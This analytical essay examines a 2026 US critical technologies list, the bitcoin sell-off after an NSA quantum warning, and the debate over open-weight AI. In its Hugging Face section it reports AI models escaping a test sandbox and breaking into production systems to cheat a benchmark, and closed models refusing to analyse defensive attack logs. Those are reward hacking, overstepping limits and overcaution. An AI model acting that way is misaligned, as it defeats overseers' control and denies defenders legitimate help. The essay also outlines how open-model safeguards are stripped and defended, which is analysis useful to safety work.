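Bitcoin fell the next day. CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* reported a 14% drop, from more than $59,000 to about $51,000, before a partial recovery to above $54,000. Grigera Naón reported a fall of just over 8% to the same low, presumably from a later starting price. Revell's (2026) *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 as NSA quantum computing warning rattles crypto markets* reported that the price fell below $50,000 on 4 December for the first time since August 2024.

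The NSA warning was probably the main cause of bitcoin's fall, but not the only one. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) quoted a research head at the asset manager CoinShares who attributed the selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptography. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026), relaying CoinDesk, also pointed to talk of higher interest rates and movements of very old coins. Traders who had borrowed to bet on a rising price then lost more than $1.4 billion in those positions, and forced sales of such positions tend to push a falling price down further.

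### How a thief could spend someone else's coins

Owning bitcoin means knowing a private key, which is a very large secret number, *d*. The owner's wallet uses it to compute a public key, *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and *dG* means adding *d* copies of *G* together under the curve's addition rule. A phone can compute *Q* from *d* almost instantly. Computing *d* from *Q* would take an ordinary computer roughly 2^128 steps with the best published methods, far more than any machine could complete.

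To spend coins, the owner uses *d* to produce a digital signature on the payment. Other computers check the signature against *Q* without ever learning *d*. If someone found a practical way to work backwards, with a quantum computer or with new mathematics, a theft would go like this:

1. The thief copies a public key from the blockchain, where anyone can read it.
2. The thief calculates the matching private key.
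3. The thief writes a payment from the victim's address to their own and signs it with that key.
4. The network checks the signature and finds it valid, because it is identical in kind to one the owner would have made.
5. A miner adds the payment to a block. The coins now belong to the thief, and there is no bank to reverse the transfer.

The thief doesn't need to alter old blocks or take control of the network. The ledger still works correctly and records the theft as an ordinary payment.

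Some coins are more exposed than others. Many address formats show only a hash of the public key until the owner first spends from the address, so a thief would have to act between the owner announcing a payment and the network confirming it, typically about ten minutes. Coins from Bitcoin's earliest days often have public keys that are already visible. CoinDesk, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), reported that four wallets untouched since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoin to safer formats within hours of the warning.

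It is unclear whether anyone can do this to Bitcoin today. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, so its advisory covers Bitcoin's curve. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" (Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). Bitcoin uses a 256-bit curve, though not one of those he names. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agency reported no leap in quantum hardware.

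His reading is plausible but remains an inference. Matishak and Martin noted that the guidance does not say the listed methods are broken, and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

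### What the warning means for the entry

The warning came more than three months after the list, so it cannot explain why the list includes digital assets. It weakens the argument that ledgers are dependable security tools, at least for ledgers that still use vulnerable signatures. It also makes bitcoin look riskier for a government to hold. On the CBS figures, a reserve of 200,000 coins would have lost about $1.6 billion in a day.

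For research, the warning modestly strengthens the case. Post-quantum cryptography already has its own line on the list, in the same area, and a sceptic could argue that this is enough. That line covers the new signature schemes, but getting a ledger to adopt one is a separate problem. A June 2026 executive order gave federal agencies deadlines for their own upgrades, including 2031 for digital signatures on their most important systems. Nobody can set such a deadline for Bitcoin, because its developers, miners and users have to agree on a change.

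They also have to choose a replacement. ML-DSA, the main federal standard for post-quantum signatures, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with about 70 for Bitcoin's current ones, so each block would hold fewer payments unless the rules changed. ML-DSA also relies on lattice mathematics, and Anthropic had just published a theoretical attack in that field. The exchange Coinbase said the attack affected neither Bitcoin's current signatures nor the hash-based ones under consideration for future upgrades, according to *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026).

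Jack Hidary, who runs the technology company SandboxAQ, considers Ethereum prepared and wants Bitcoin to move faster on post-quantum security (Combs, 2026, *Bitcoin plummets as experts warn 'window is closing' to adopt post-quantum standards*). His company sells post-quantum security, so he has a commercial reason to urge haste.

Even a good upgrade would not protect the coins of people who have died or lost their keys, because only the holder of a key can move coins to a new kind of address. Bitcoin's users would have to decide whether to freeze those coins or leave them open to theft.

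## The case that leaving out open-weight AI was a mistake

The argument for open-weight models was well developed before anyone applied it to the strategy. The AI industry had presented it to Washington in July, and Michael Schiffer made his version in an essay on American technology policy on 18 August. A day later, Tucker used the argument to criticize the strategy.

### Tucker's charge

According to The Next Web, Tucker complains that the White House has backed a few politically connected companies, whose approach to AI uses a great deal of energy, over cheaper methods that are gaining ground among researchers. A short Royal Australian Air Force study note on the strategy relays similar concerns from unnamed critics, who worry that a focus on large foundation models will crowd out other approaches, make armed forces less flexible and help China.

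Tucker has shown an interest in cheaper AI before. The summary of his earlier Nextgov article, "For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller", mentions a model "that could run on a laptop". The energy complaint makes most sense for models that small. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can handle. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes at the same precision and needs several data-centre chips.

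But size and openness are separate properties. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is open and has about a trillion weights. The big developers of closed models all sell small, cheap models alongside their large ones. An entry for open-weight models would therefore do little for low-energy AI unless it also mentioned efficiency, and none of the 12 AI subfields does.

On cost, the strategy is less one-sided than Tucker suggests. The White House writes that military solutions "must be both affordable and effective" and wants large numbers of cheap platforms to complement a few sophisticated ones. But that passage is about hardware such as drones, and the White House does not extend the reasoning to AI models. It also took data centres off the list, which seems inconsistent with favouring the companies that depend on them most.

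The weakest part of the charge is the claim that political connections decided what went on the list, because open weights would then probably be on it. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX all signed the July letter in favour of open weights, as did 1789 Capital, an investment firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has publicly championed open-weight models. The best-known company that did not sign is Anthropic, which the administration had blacklisted from federal contracts in February.

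A better version of Tucker's complaint starts from the White House's own principles. In the pillar on resilience, the White House tells agencies to look for "technology-based single points of failure". It also recommends redundancy, including "duplicating a function across systems that do not share the same vulnerabilities", and gives the nuclear triad as the model because no single breakthrough would defeat submarines, missiles and bombers together.

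An army that runs most of its AI on two or three closed services has this weakness, because an outage, breach or policy change at one company could disable many systems at once. A model that the army keeps on its own machines has flaws too, but different ones. The White House applied its reasoning to power grids, satellites and medical supply chains, and could easily have applied it to open-weight AI.

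### Schiffer's argument, step by step

Schiffer is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and a senior adviser at Scalare Advisors. His *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, published by Just Security, opposes proposals to stop American developers from publishing the weights of their most advanced models.

He begins by describing how, for most of a decade, Washington has tried to stay ahead by controlling chokepoints, the few places where it can cut a rival off from something essential. Export controls on advanced chips, investment screening and sanctions lists all work this way.

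Schiffer also argues that open release has made export controls less effective. Chinese companies have kept publishing better models despite the chip controls, and published models spread more easily than shipments of chips. He would keep the controls because he thinks they still hold China back in chipmaking equipment and can give the US more time, but he argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. That may go a little too far, because Chinese developers still need advanced chips to train their next models.

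He also argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to train a frontier model, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They will adapt open models to their own language, laws and software. If American developers don't publish good open models, these users will turn to Chinese ones.

Schiffer's most important claim is that the country whose models become the world's building blocks will collect the commercial returns and have lasting influence over security, standards and trust. He offers little evidence for this, and it is not obvious. A ministry that downloads Qwen pays Alibaba nothing, and Alibaba cannot switch the model off. A student in Helsinki started Linux, the open operating system that runs most of the world's servers, but this gives Finland no control over those servers.

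Android is a more helpful precedent for him. Google gives the core operating system away and earns money and influence through the app store and services that usually come with it. Alibaba could do something similar with its large cloud business. An open model also carries its developer's decisions about what to refuse and how to describe disputed events, though a skilled user can train much of that out.

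Schiffer concludes that shutting down American open releases would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This is hard to dispute if Chinese companies keep publishing theirs. He wants an "affirmative" strategy instead, and would judge it by whether engineers still want to build companies in the United States, allies adopt American standards, and American universities still attract foreign talent.

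Tucker's use of the essay against the August 2026 strategy is a stretch. Leaving open-weight AI off the list does not stop anyone from publishing weights. The strategy also includes some of what Schiffer asks for, such as plans to attract foreign researchers and a commitment to take part in international standards bodies. The essay makes a good case that the United States needs competitive open models, but it doesn't show that the strategy hinders them.

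### The July letter

The letter that Microsoft published on 24 July initially had 25 corporate signatories. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and said that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model. The second claim is true only of the signatories' own models, since Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud.

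Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios, although both offer mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

The companies make an economic argument similar to Tucker's. They say most tasks do not need the most powerful model, so organisations should be able to run efficient, specialised models for everyday work and pay for a frontier model only when they need one. They add that open weights protect customers from being locked in to one supplier and let outside researchers inspect a model for flaws and fix them.

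They ask the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want officials to keep treating distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, as legitimate when it does not involve misappropriation. They do not ask for open models to be added to the critical technologies list.

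The letter's timing explains its emphasis on restrictions. As Tom's Hardware noted, reports four days earlier had said the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, though the letter does not mention China. The companies were trying to prevent a ban, and by that measure a list that omits open weights is a fairly good result for them.

Companies on both sides have financial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. On the Monday after the letter, it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members call open models "defensive assets, not liabilities" but also say the world needs closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) observed that their valuations depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. OpenAI's signature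 is more informative than Nvidia's because cheap open models could hurt OpenAI's main business, though signing a general letter commits a company to very little.

### Whose open models the world builds on

The most quoted evidence comes from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share AI models. Schiffer says Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the past year. The American share was 36.5% in the twelve months to February 2026, and his figure for Chinese models appears to cover the same period. If so, it was six months old when he used it.

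Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests certain files belonging to a model. A company whose test servers fetch the same small model every night can add hundreds of downloads a year, while another might download a large model once and use it to serve a million customers. Small models tend to dominate the totals because they are quick to download and easy to experiment with. Downloads are a reasonable sign of what developers are trying out but a poor sign of what businesses rely on. Schiffer concedes that downloads don't by themselves translate into products, revenue or deployment.

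The shares also depend on what researchers count. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre and colleagues put the Chinese share of downloads at about 17% and the American share at about 16% for the year to August 2025. China has a small lead in both counts, but the percentages in this one are less than half as large, probably because the two counts treat older models and models of unclear origin differently.

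Schiffer also cites a count of more than 200,000 derivative models that developers have made from Alibaba's Qwen family. A derivative can be anything from a version that a hospital spent months training on its own records to a compressed copy that a hobbyist uploaded in an afternoon and nobody used. The total doesn't measure how many finished products contain a Qwen model, but it does show that many developers know how to work with Qwen. That matters because their tools and habits will make the next Qwen model easier to adopt.

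OpenRouter's data better reflect actual use, because the service passes users' requests to hundreds of models and can measure how much text each one processes. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of 100 trillion tokens (a token is a fragment of text, typically a bit shorter than a word). Chinese open models averaged about 13% of weekly traffic over a year, rising from around 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in their best weeks. Open models from other countries averaged about 14%, and closed models handled most of the rest.

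OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they want a choice of models and often a low price. OpenRouter does not handle the much larger volume of requests that go directly to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or anything that runs on a user's own machine. More than half of the open-model traffic in the study was role-play, such as interactive fiction. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenRouter and signed the July letter.

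Together, the figures support Schiffer's claim that Chinese companies have quickly become at least equal to American ones as suppliers of open models. They give much less support to the idea that the world's important systems already run on Chinese AI. Someone who wants the United States to lead in this field could reasonably be worried by the first point alone.

### How far behind the open models are

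Security agencies have reason to care who makes open models because these models are not years behind closed ones. In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter analysis of Moonshot's new model, judged it the closest that open models had come to the frontier since DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that startled American investors in January 2025. Kimi K3 ranked third on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, behind one Claude model and one OpenAI model.

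Willison reported that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored higher, with 55 on the same index. That put it behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of another Anthropic model and two other leading American models, all at 53. Moonshot had not yet published the weights but planned to. K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI, so open models were not always cheaper than closed ones.

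Developers of closed models have since released stronger ones. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

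These estimates partly support the critics. They show the United States leading in closed models and trailing in open ones, a weakness one might expect a strategy for technological leadership to mention. But the best Chinese open model is only about three months ahead of the best American one, and one good American release could close that gap. A single index is also a weak guide to reliability on a particular job, and developers have an incentive to tune their models to well-known tests.

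TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported on the day of the letter that the US government had accused Moonshot of large-scale theft from American companies. If the accusation is right, part of Kimi's strength came from closed American models, and open development deserves less of the credit for how close Moonshot got.

### When a force needs its own model

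Military arguments for open weights often start with unreliable communications on the battlefield. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels 2026) advises American forces to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connectivity or none. An enemy can jam radio links, cut cables and strike data centres. Transmitting is also dangerous, because signals reveal where a headquarters is. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the example of Ukrainian strikes on Russian command posts at Chornobaivka. A radar that can identify an incoming drone by itself does not have to wait for a distant server.

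"Relying on the cloud creates a lot of vulnerabilities," Jake Steckler, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, told The Washington Times (2026). *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks. Steckler found that Ukraine's combination of Western cloud services, its own data centres and small computers near the front was already under strain as the army used more AI for targeting and coordination. He wants funding to favour places where troops have no access to cloud computing.

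He also found that the best object-detection models perform roughly 30% worse on devices in the field than in the laboratory. The Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure under its own control, but Congress had not approved the request when The Next Web described his paper in August.

Steckler does not discuss open weights, and his evidence does not directly support them. A drone needs a small model on board, but the manufacturer can install a closed one and keep the rights to it. Closed models can also run on networks cut off from the public internet. Toh and Mullins (2026) note in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Anthropic's models were the first foundation models on the military's classified networks. A lack of connection is a good reason to invest in small models and rugged computers, whether the weights are open or closed.

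Open weights matter more when a military cannot count on its supplier. Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the administration designated the company a "supply chain risk". Toh and Mullins write that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems and that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Whoever was right in that dispute, no company's terms of service could have interrupted those systems if they had used an open model.

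The administration chose a different remedy, a June 2026 presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) that bans vendor "kill switches" (Stan, 2026, *Trump signs NSPM-11 to rush AI into military, block China*). A contract that stops a supplier from turning a model off solves the most urgent part of the problem without open weights, but it does not guarantee that the supplier will keep improving the model, or that anyone else can if the supplier loses interest or goes out of business.

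CSIS's 2024 paper *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* is most convincing on maintenance. A model that interprets intelligence reports may need retraining when an enemy changes its methods. Only the developer can retrain a closed model, so it can charge nearly whatever it wants, whereas several contractors can compete to retrain an open one.

The Army already applies this reasoning to aircraft. In its nearly $70 billion programme for a new assault helicopter, it rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for an open, modular design. The winner gave the Army full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. CSIS argues that model weights are the AI equivalent of that data, and that closed developers are unlikely to hand theirs over.

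CSIS adds that open models could bring more suppliers into the defence market, run on the Pentagon's own machines without outside access, and serve specialised needs that big commercial developers ignore. One such need is searching classified archives by meaning instead of by keyword, a type of search for which open models led the rankings. The armed forces have also long used open-source software, including versions of Linux on warships and missile-warning satellites.

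The study is a preliminary assessment and doesn't quantify the savings. It recommends that the Pentagon compare open and closed models on real tasks and record where it uses open ones. Both kinds of model have improved greatly since 2024, so the comparison would have to be new.

James Marks, a retired Army general, argues in Fortune (2026) that open models give a military "genuine operational control" because it can audit them, adapt them to a mission and maintain them regardless of a company's priorities. That control is real, but a military that runs its own model needs engineers to update it, test it and protect it from tampering, which a closed supplier would otherwise do.

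The Pentagon also needs a model it can trust, which almost certainly rules out Chinese models for sensitive military work. That leaves American and allied models, so the six-month gap is the relevant one. A good model from six months ago would usually be enough for summarising reports or planning maintenance, but it might not be enough for cyber operations against an opponent with newer tools.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

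The clearest civilian example came from Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI models being tested in a sealed environment broke out, used a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's production systems in an attempt to cheat on the benchmark. Hugging Face then needed to work out from its logs what the models had done. According to Axios, commercial closed models refused to analyse the logs because of security concerns. The company instead used open models that it could run itself, including a Chinese one.

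The closed models refused because logs of an attack contain the attacker's commands and code, so a request to interpret them looks much like a request for help with hacking. A closed model's safeguards cannot easily distinguish the investigator from the intruder, and the investigator cannot adjust them. Running an open model on Hugging Face's own servers avoided this problem and kept the logs, which might have contained passwords or customer data, inside the company.

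Supporters of open weights can fairly say that a safeguard meant to stop attackers delayed defenders. Developers of closed models could reduce the problem by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer refusals, but a company has to arrange that before an attack, and smaller organisations may not qualify. The case also shows why it matters which country an open model comes from. A private company was free to use a Chinese model in an emergency, but an American agency investigating a breach of its own systems would want an equally good American one.

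### Would a line on the list produce any models?

Even if the United States needs better open models, critics would still have to show that an entry in Appendix A would help create them. The list comes with no money, and the companies that train large models decide whether to publish them for commercial reasons. Nvidia was rapidly expanding its Nemotron family of open models in July, without a White House designation, because it expected the models to increase its sales of chips and software, as Axios reported.

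Official encouragement has had modest results so far. The AI Action Plan endorsed open models in July 2025, and in August 2026 the National Cyber Director still hoped the world would adopt them, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). At the end of 2026, the best open model is Chinese. American open models might have been weaker without the endorsement, but another statement like it is unlikely to change much.

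The best answer to the objection is that an entry could direct research towards work companies neglect. Nvidia has no strong reason to pay for a test that compares its models with a rival's, or for a free dataset that helps everyone equally. Small models for obscure military tasks may never earn enough to interest a large developer. These resemble the shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods that the July signatories asked for, and federal research agencies are well placed to fund them. An entry such as "secure and efficient open-weight models" would give agency officials a reason to do so, and would put the subject on the agenda when OSTP draws up a more detailed AI plan.

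That is a sensible argument for a small change to the list, but the omission is far from "glaring", because agencies can already fund the same research under the entries for foundation models and AI security.

Government purchasing would probably do more. FedScoop noted that the AI Action Plan supports open models but does not mention encouraging the federal government to use them. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told FedScoop in 2023 that open-source technology struggled to find a market and that the government could provide one through its procurement rules. The Army's helicopter contract shows how this might work. If the Pentagon insisted on the right to inspect, retrain and keep the weights of the models it pays for, suppliers of open models would have a large customer, and closed developers would have to decide whether to match the terms.

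## The case that the omission decides little

Two of the best points in the White House's favour come from The Next Web: the subfields are only illustrative, and more detailed plans should follow. Nobody seems to have built these points into a full argument in public. The strongest version would probably run like this:

1. The White House presents the subfields as examples.
2. "Foundation models" is one of them, and it covers open and closed models alike.
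3. Open release is a way of distributing a model, not a separate technology.
4. The list does not name closed models either, so its silence favours neither side.
5. A more detailed plan for AI is still to come.

If these arguments are right, the omission did not change or reveal the government's policy on open models. Most of them are fairly convincing, but the claim about distribution is hard to reconcile with the list's wording.

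### Examples and general entries

Stony Brook University, which uses the list, accepts the White House's caveat and tells its researchers that the subfields are not comprehensive. Appendix B of the strategy also supports this reading. Its table matches technologies to military and homeland needs, such as undersea warfare and border security, and has a row for each of the 14 areas but none for any subfield.

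Still, people tend to pick examples that are important or typical, and the White House could have added another to the twelve it listed under AI. The omission is therefore some evidence, though the caveat makes it weaker.

The same argument applies to the digital assets entry. If the choice of examples is poor evidence of priority, whether high or low, the entry does not show that the White House favours crypto.

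The AI area seems to cover almost any open-weight model. A small network that detects drones in camera images is probably not a foundation model, but it still falls under perception and recognition.

The weakness of a general entry is that it permits work on open models but does not require any. An agency could spend its whole foundation-model budget on closed services and still follow the list.

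The administration's research priorities for fiscal year 2028, which matter more for budgets than the list does, also omit open-weight models. Kratsios and Vought (2026) set out these priorities in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, a memorandum of 21 July that doesn't mention digital assets either. They do ask agencies to propose foundation models for scientific fields such as fusion and biotechnology, as "shared, pre-competitive assets for the research community".

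A national laboratory could share a model without publishing its weights by keeping the model on its own computers and giving researchers accounts. But publishing the weights is an obvious way to share a model, and an agency that proposed it could cite the memorandum in support.

### Silence about closed models

None of the twelve AI subfields contains the words "closed", "proprietary" or "commercial". Neutral wording can still favor one kind of model over another, but here some effects favor open models and others favor closed ones.

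Interpretability researchers need to see inside a model, which companies that sell access to closed models rarely allow. University work under "Interpretability and control" therefore relies heavily on open weights. A hospital that wants to help train a model without sending its records elsewhere usually needs a copy of the model. But an agency that just wants the most capable foundation model will usually end up with a closed one.

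The ledger entry likewise does not distinguish public blockchains from private ones. That distinction matters a great deal to people who work on ledgers, but headline writers did not accuse the White House of leaving out public blockchains.

### Whether open release is a technology

If a company sells access to a model for six months and then publishes the weights, the file stays the same and only who can have a copy changes.

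The July industry letter supports this view. Microsoft and its co-signatories define open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". That definition describes what users can do with a model, and it would fit a language model or a weather model. A list of critical technologies would therefore not need a separate entry for open-weight models, just as a list of important medicines would not need one for generics.

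The comparison with medicines does not hold for security. A generic drug is no more dangerous than the branded one, but Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that publishing a model ends its developer's control over it. The list is about security, and open and closed models pose different security problems even though the technology is the same.

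The White House also listed items that are not strictly technologies. Several entries specify a use, a user or a quality, such as "Hardened operating systems for consumer use", "Cost-effective on-demand and reusable space launch" and "Edge computing and devices for tactical environments". "Access to and use of cislunar space and novel orbits" is an activity (cislunar space is the region between the Earth and the Moon), and "Digital assets" is a class of assets.

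If the drafters had a rule that let these in and kept open-weight models out, it should be possible to work out what it was. Here are five candidates, tested on three of the listed entries and on open-weight models:

| Possible rule: an entry must... | Consumer operating systems | Reusable launch | Digital assets | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name a technology and nothing else | No | No | No | No |
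| name a technology, with or without a use, user or quality | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| set engineers a distinct problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| state what a thing does or withstands, not who may have it | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| name something that matters to national security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule that explained the omission would produce the pattern "yes, yes, yes, no", and none of these rules does. The fourth rule comes closest, because "hardened" and "reusable" describe performance, while "open-weight" describes access. But "for consumer use" describes a market, and the rule would admit ledgers without the words "and digital assets".

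So open release is indeed a way of distributing a model, but this does not explain why open-weight models are missing.

The loose drafting that undermines the claim about distribution helps the critics less than one might expect, because it also makes the omission less informative. If the White House had applied a strict test, leaving out something that passed it would suggest a deliberate choice. A list without a strict test is what one would expect if many officials had each suggested the technologies they knew about. In that case, open-weight models might be missing because nobody proposed them, or because somebody thought "Foundation models" already covered them.

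### Safeguards that survive tampering

Some technical work is worth doing mainly because models are open. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the United States to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. The hardest part is probably building safeguards that users can't easily remove.

The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Once a model is on someone else's machine, the developer can count only on the safeguards in the weights, which are often fragile. A user can weaken them by briefly training the model on examples of it complying with harmful requests, or by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights to suppress it.

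Researchers have tried two main defences. One is to rehearse the attack during training:

1. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model and trains the copy to misbehave, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how well the attack worked.
3. The developer adjusts the original model so that the same attack would work less well, while checking that it can still do ordinary tasks.
4. The developer repeats this with many different attacks.

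The drawback is that an attacker may use a method that the developer did not rehearse, or simply train for longer.

The other defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI group, and the UK AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 with models of about 7 billion weights. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, far more than models with safeguards added later. But they could still use dangerous information that a user pasted into the prompt.

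This research would qualify as a technology by almost any standard, and it is no narrower than "Adaptive optics" or "High entropy alloys", which have their own entries. It also fits under "Adversarial robustness and AI security", because "AI security" is broad enough to cover tampering with the weights.

The work is also useful for closed models, because someone who stole a closed model's weights could attack its safeguards in the same way.

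Another problem for users of open models is checking that a downloaded copy matches the one the developer published, with no hidden changes. Such checks could come under "Computing supply chain security and assurance", which is in the same area of the list as digital assets.

### The critics' reply

Critics can answer that officials act on the list's literal wording. Tom's Hardware wrote that additions to and deletions from the list "carry serious weight". A programme officer with 40 proposals to sort may well search the appendix for a matching phrase without thinking much about what "illustrate" means.

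Some readers will not see the promise of more detailed plans. It is on the page before the White House appendix, and Lehigh University's website reproduces the appendix, including the caveat, but not that page.

The critics can also point out that the 2026 list drops the previous version's warning against reading it as a priority list. Ambrose (2024) began his report on that version, *White House Tweaks List of Critical and Emerging Technologies*, with this warning. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* highlighted the plan's section on open models, and someone who remembered that section could reasonably wonder whether the White House had lost interest in them.

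This is a fair worry about how people might use the list, but it is weaker as an account of what the White House intended. Open-weight AI was not on the 2024 list either, so a programme officer who compared the two versions would see no change to its status. Removing an existing entry, as the White House did with data centres, would have been a much clearer signal.

### How much the silence shows

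The omission is evidence of lower priority only if a White House that still supported open models would probably have listed them. Suppose someone thought, before seeing the list, that there was a 20% chance that the White House had downgraded open models, and that if it had, it would certainly have left them off. The omission then changes the estimate according to this formula, in which *p* is the chance that a supportive White House would have left them off anyway:

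new odds of a downgrade = old odds × (1 / *p*)

If the chance of a downgrade starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), the omission raises it only to about 24% when *p* is 80%, but to about 56% when *p* is 20%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the dispute is mostly about *p*.

There are good reasons to think that *p* is high. Kratsios, OSTP's director, also left open-weight models out of the July memorandum. Yet Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that in August 2025 he suggested the government opposed export controls on them. Administration officials discuss open models when AI is the main subject, as in the AI Action Plan, but evidently not always when they cover all of science. The 2026 list is similarly broad and gives each technology only a few words.

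National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross endorsed American open models about two weeks before the strategy came out, calling them a "vital" part of the country's AI, according to Nextgov. It would be odd for the White House to drop the subject so soon, though Cairncross does not run OSTP and may have had no say in the list.

No public document or official statement so far describes the omission as deliberate, and OSTP does not appear to have commented on it. Kratsios said in a post on X that the strategy should focus more American research on military capabilities, homeland defence and economic security. The parts of the post that MeriTalk quoted do not mention open weights or any other subfield. He added that scientists could overcome any challenge "if we make clear the needs of the nation". A critic could reply that the White House did not make the need for open-weight AI clear.

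*What Is the White House's AI Action Plan?*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, summarises remarks in which Kratsios said the administration still supported both open and closed models. But he was responding to rumours of an executive order against open weights, and the post gives no date for the remarks, so they do not explain the list.

Officials could also have left the phrase out on purpose without giving American open models a lower priority. Semafor reported in July 2026 that a senior White House official had not ruled out executive action over China-related concerns about open-source models. An administration that wanted to promote American open models but was still deciding what to do about Chinese ones might have preferred a neutral entry. This is speculation, but it means that even proof that the omission was deliberate would not show that the White House had lost interest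 in American open models.

The promised AI plan should be more informative. The Next Web wrote that it would show whether the White House had left out open weights on purpose, but it might not if it covers them. Officials could have added them in response to the criticism, so their inclusion would not reveal what the drafters were thinking in August. If a long plan devoted entirely to AI also omits them, space or wording will be a much less plausible explanation.

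## The case for caution about open-weight models

People who urge caution argue that a government should not promote open release of the most capable models without conditions. Few of them want to ban open-weight models. Their argument bears on the 2026 list because Tucker and other critics wanted the White House to encourage open weights. Someone who urges caution could accept an entry on making open models safer, but would object to one that simply favoured openness.

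### What a developer gives up

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its two most capable models. According to Lawfare, officials worried about a possible way round the models' cyber safeguards. Khawam recounts that Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order may have been clumsy, but Anthropic could obey it because it controlled access. If the weights had been public, nobody could have switched the models off.

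A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's use, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Only the safeguards in the weights remain, and users can often remove them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made these points in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

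Developers can't recall a model's weights once they have released them. This hardly matters for most models, because they can't do much harm. But the developer of a very capable open-weight model has to judge its danger before release, even though people keep finding new uses for a model long afterwards. The developer of a closed model can still restrict or withdraw it if it proves more dangerous than expected.

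Some Chinese developers seem to accept part of this argument. Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot said it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

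### Anthropic's position and who would gain from it

Anthropic set out its position on 27 July 2026, three days after the date on the industry letter supporting open weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

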